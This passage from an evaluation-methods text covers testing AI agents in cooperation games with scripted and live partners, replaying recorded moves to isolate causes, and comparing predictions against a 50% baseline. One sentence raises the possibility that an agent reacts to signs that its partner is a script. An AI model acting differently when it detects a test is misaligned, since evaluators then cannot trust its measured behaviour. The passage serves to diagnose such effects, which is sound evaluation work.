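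A team made entirely of copies is still worth testing if someone plans to use one, but the evaluator should report its results separately because it changes every partner at once. For groups of more than two, or tasks with several kinds of action, this simple formula won't be enough, and the evaluator can instead simulate the group from the measured response rates.

If a prediction fails, the evaluator can check whether the agent responded to the same recent moves in the same way with live and scripted partners. If it did, the error is probably in the partner's curve or in the calculation. If it didn't, the agent may be reacting to messages, to a longer history or to signs that its partner is a script.

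Replaying a live partner's recorded moves as a fixed sequence helps tell these apart. The replay should keep the original messages and the description of the partner, and the comparison is valid only until the tested agent makes a move that differs from the recording. Up to that point, the agent has seen the same things, so it should make each choice with the same probability in both versions. If the probabilities differ, something in the set-up has changed. Otherwise, the evaluator can remove the messages or change the description, one at a time, to see which of them the agent was reacting to.

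The scripted predictions should also be more accurate than a simple guess, such as 50% for every partner, the rate at which two copies of A settle. Suppose A actually cooperates 75%, 50% and 30% of the time with the three partners in the table. The predictions would be off by an average of 7 percentage points and the simple guess by 15, so the scripts would have cut the error by about half. If the simple guess were just as accurate, the evaluator would have no reason to rely on the scripted test for groups like these.
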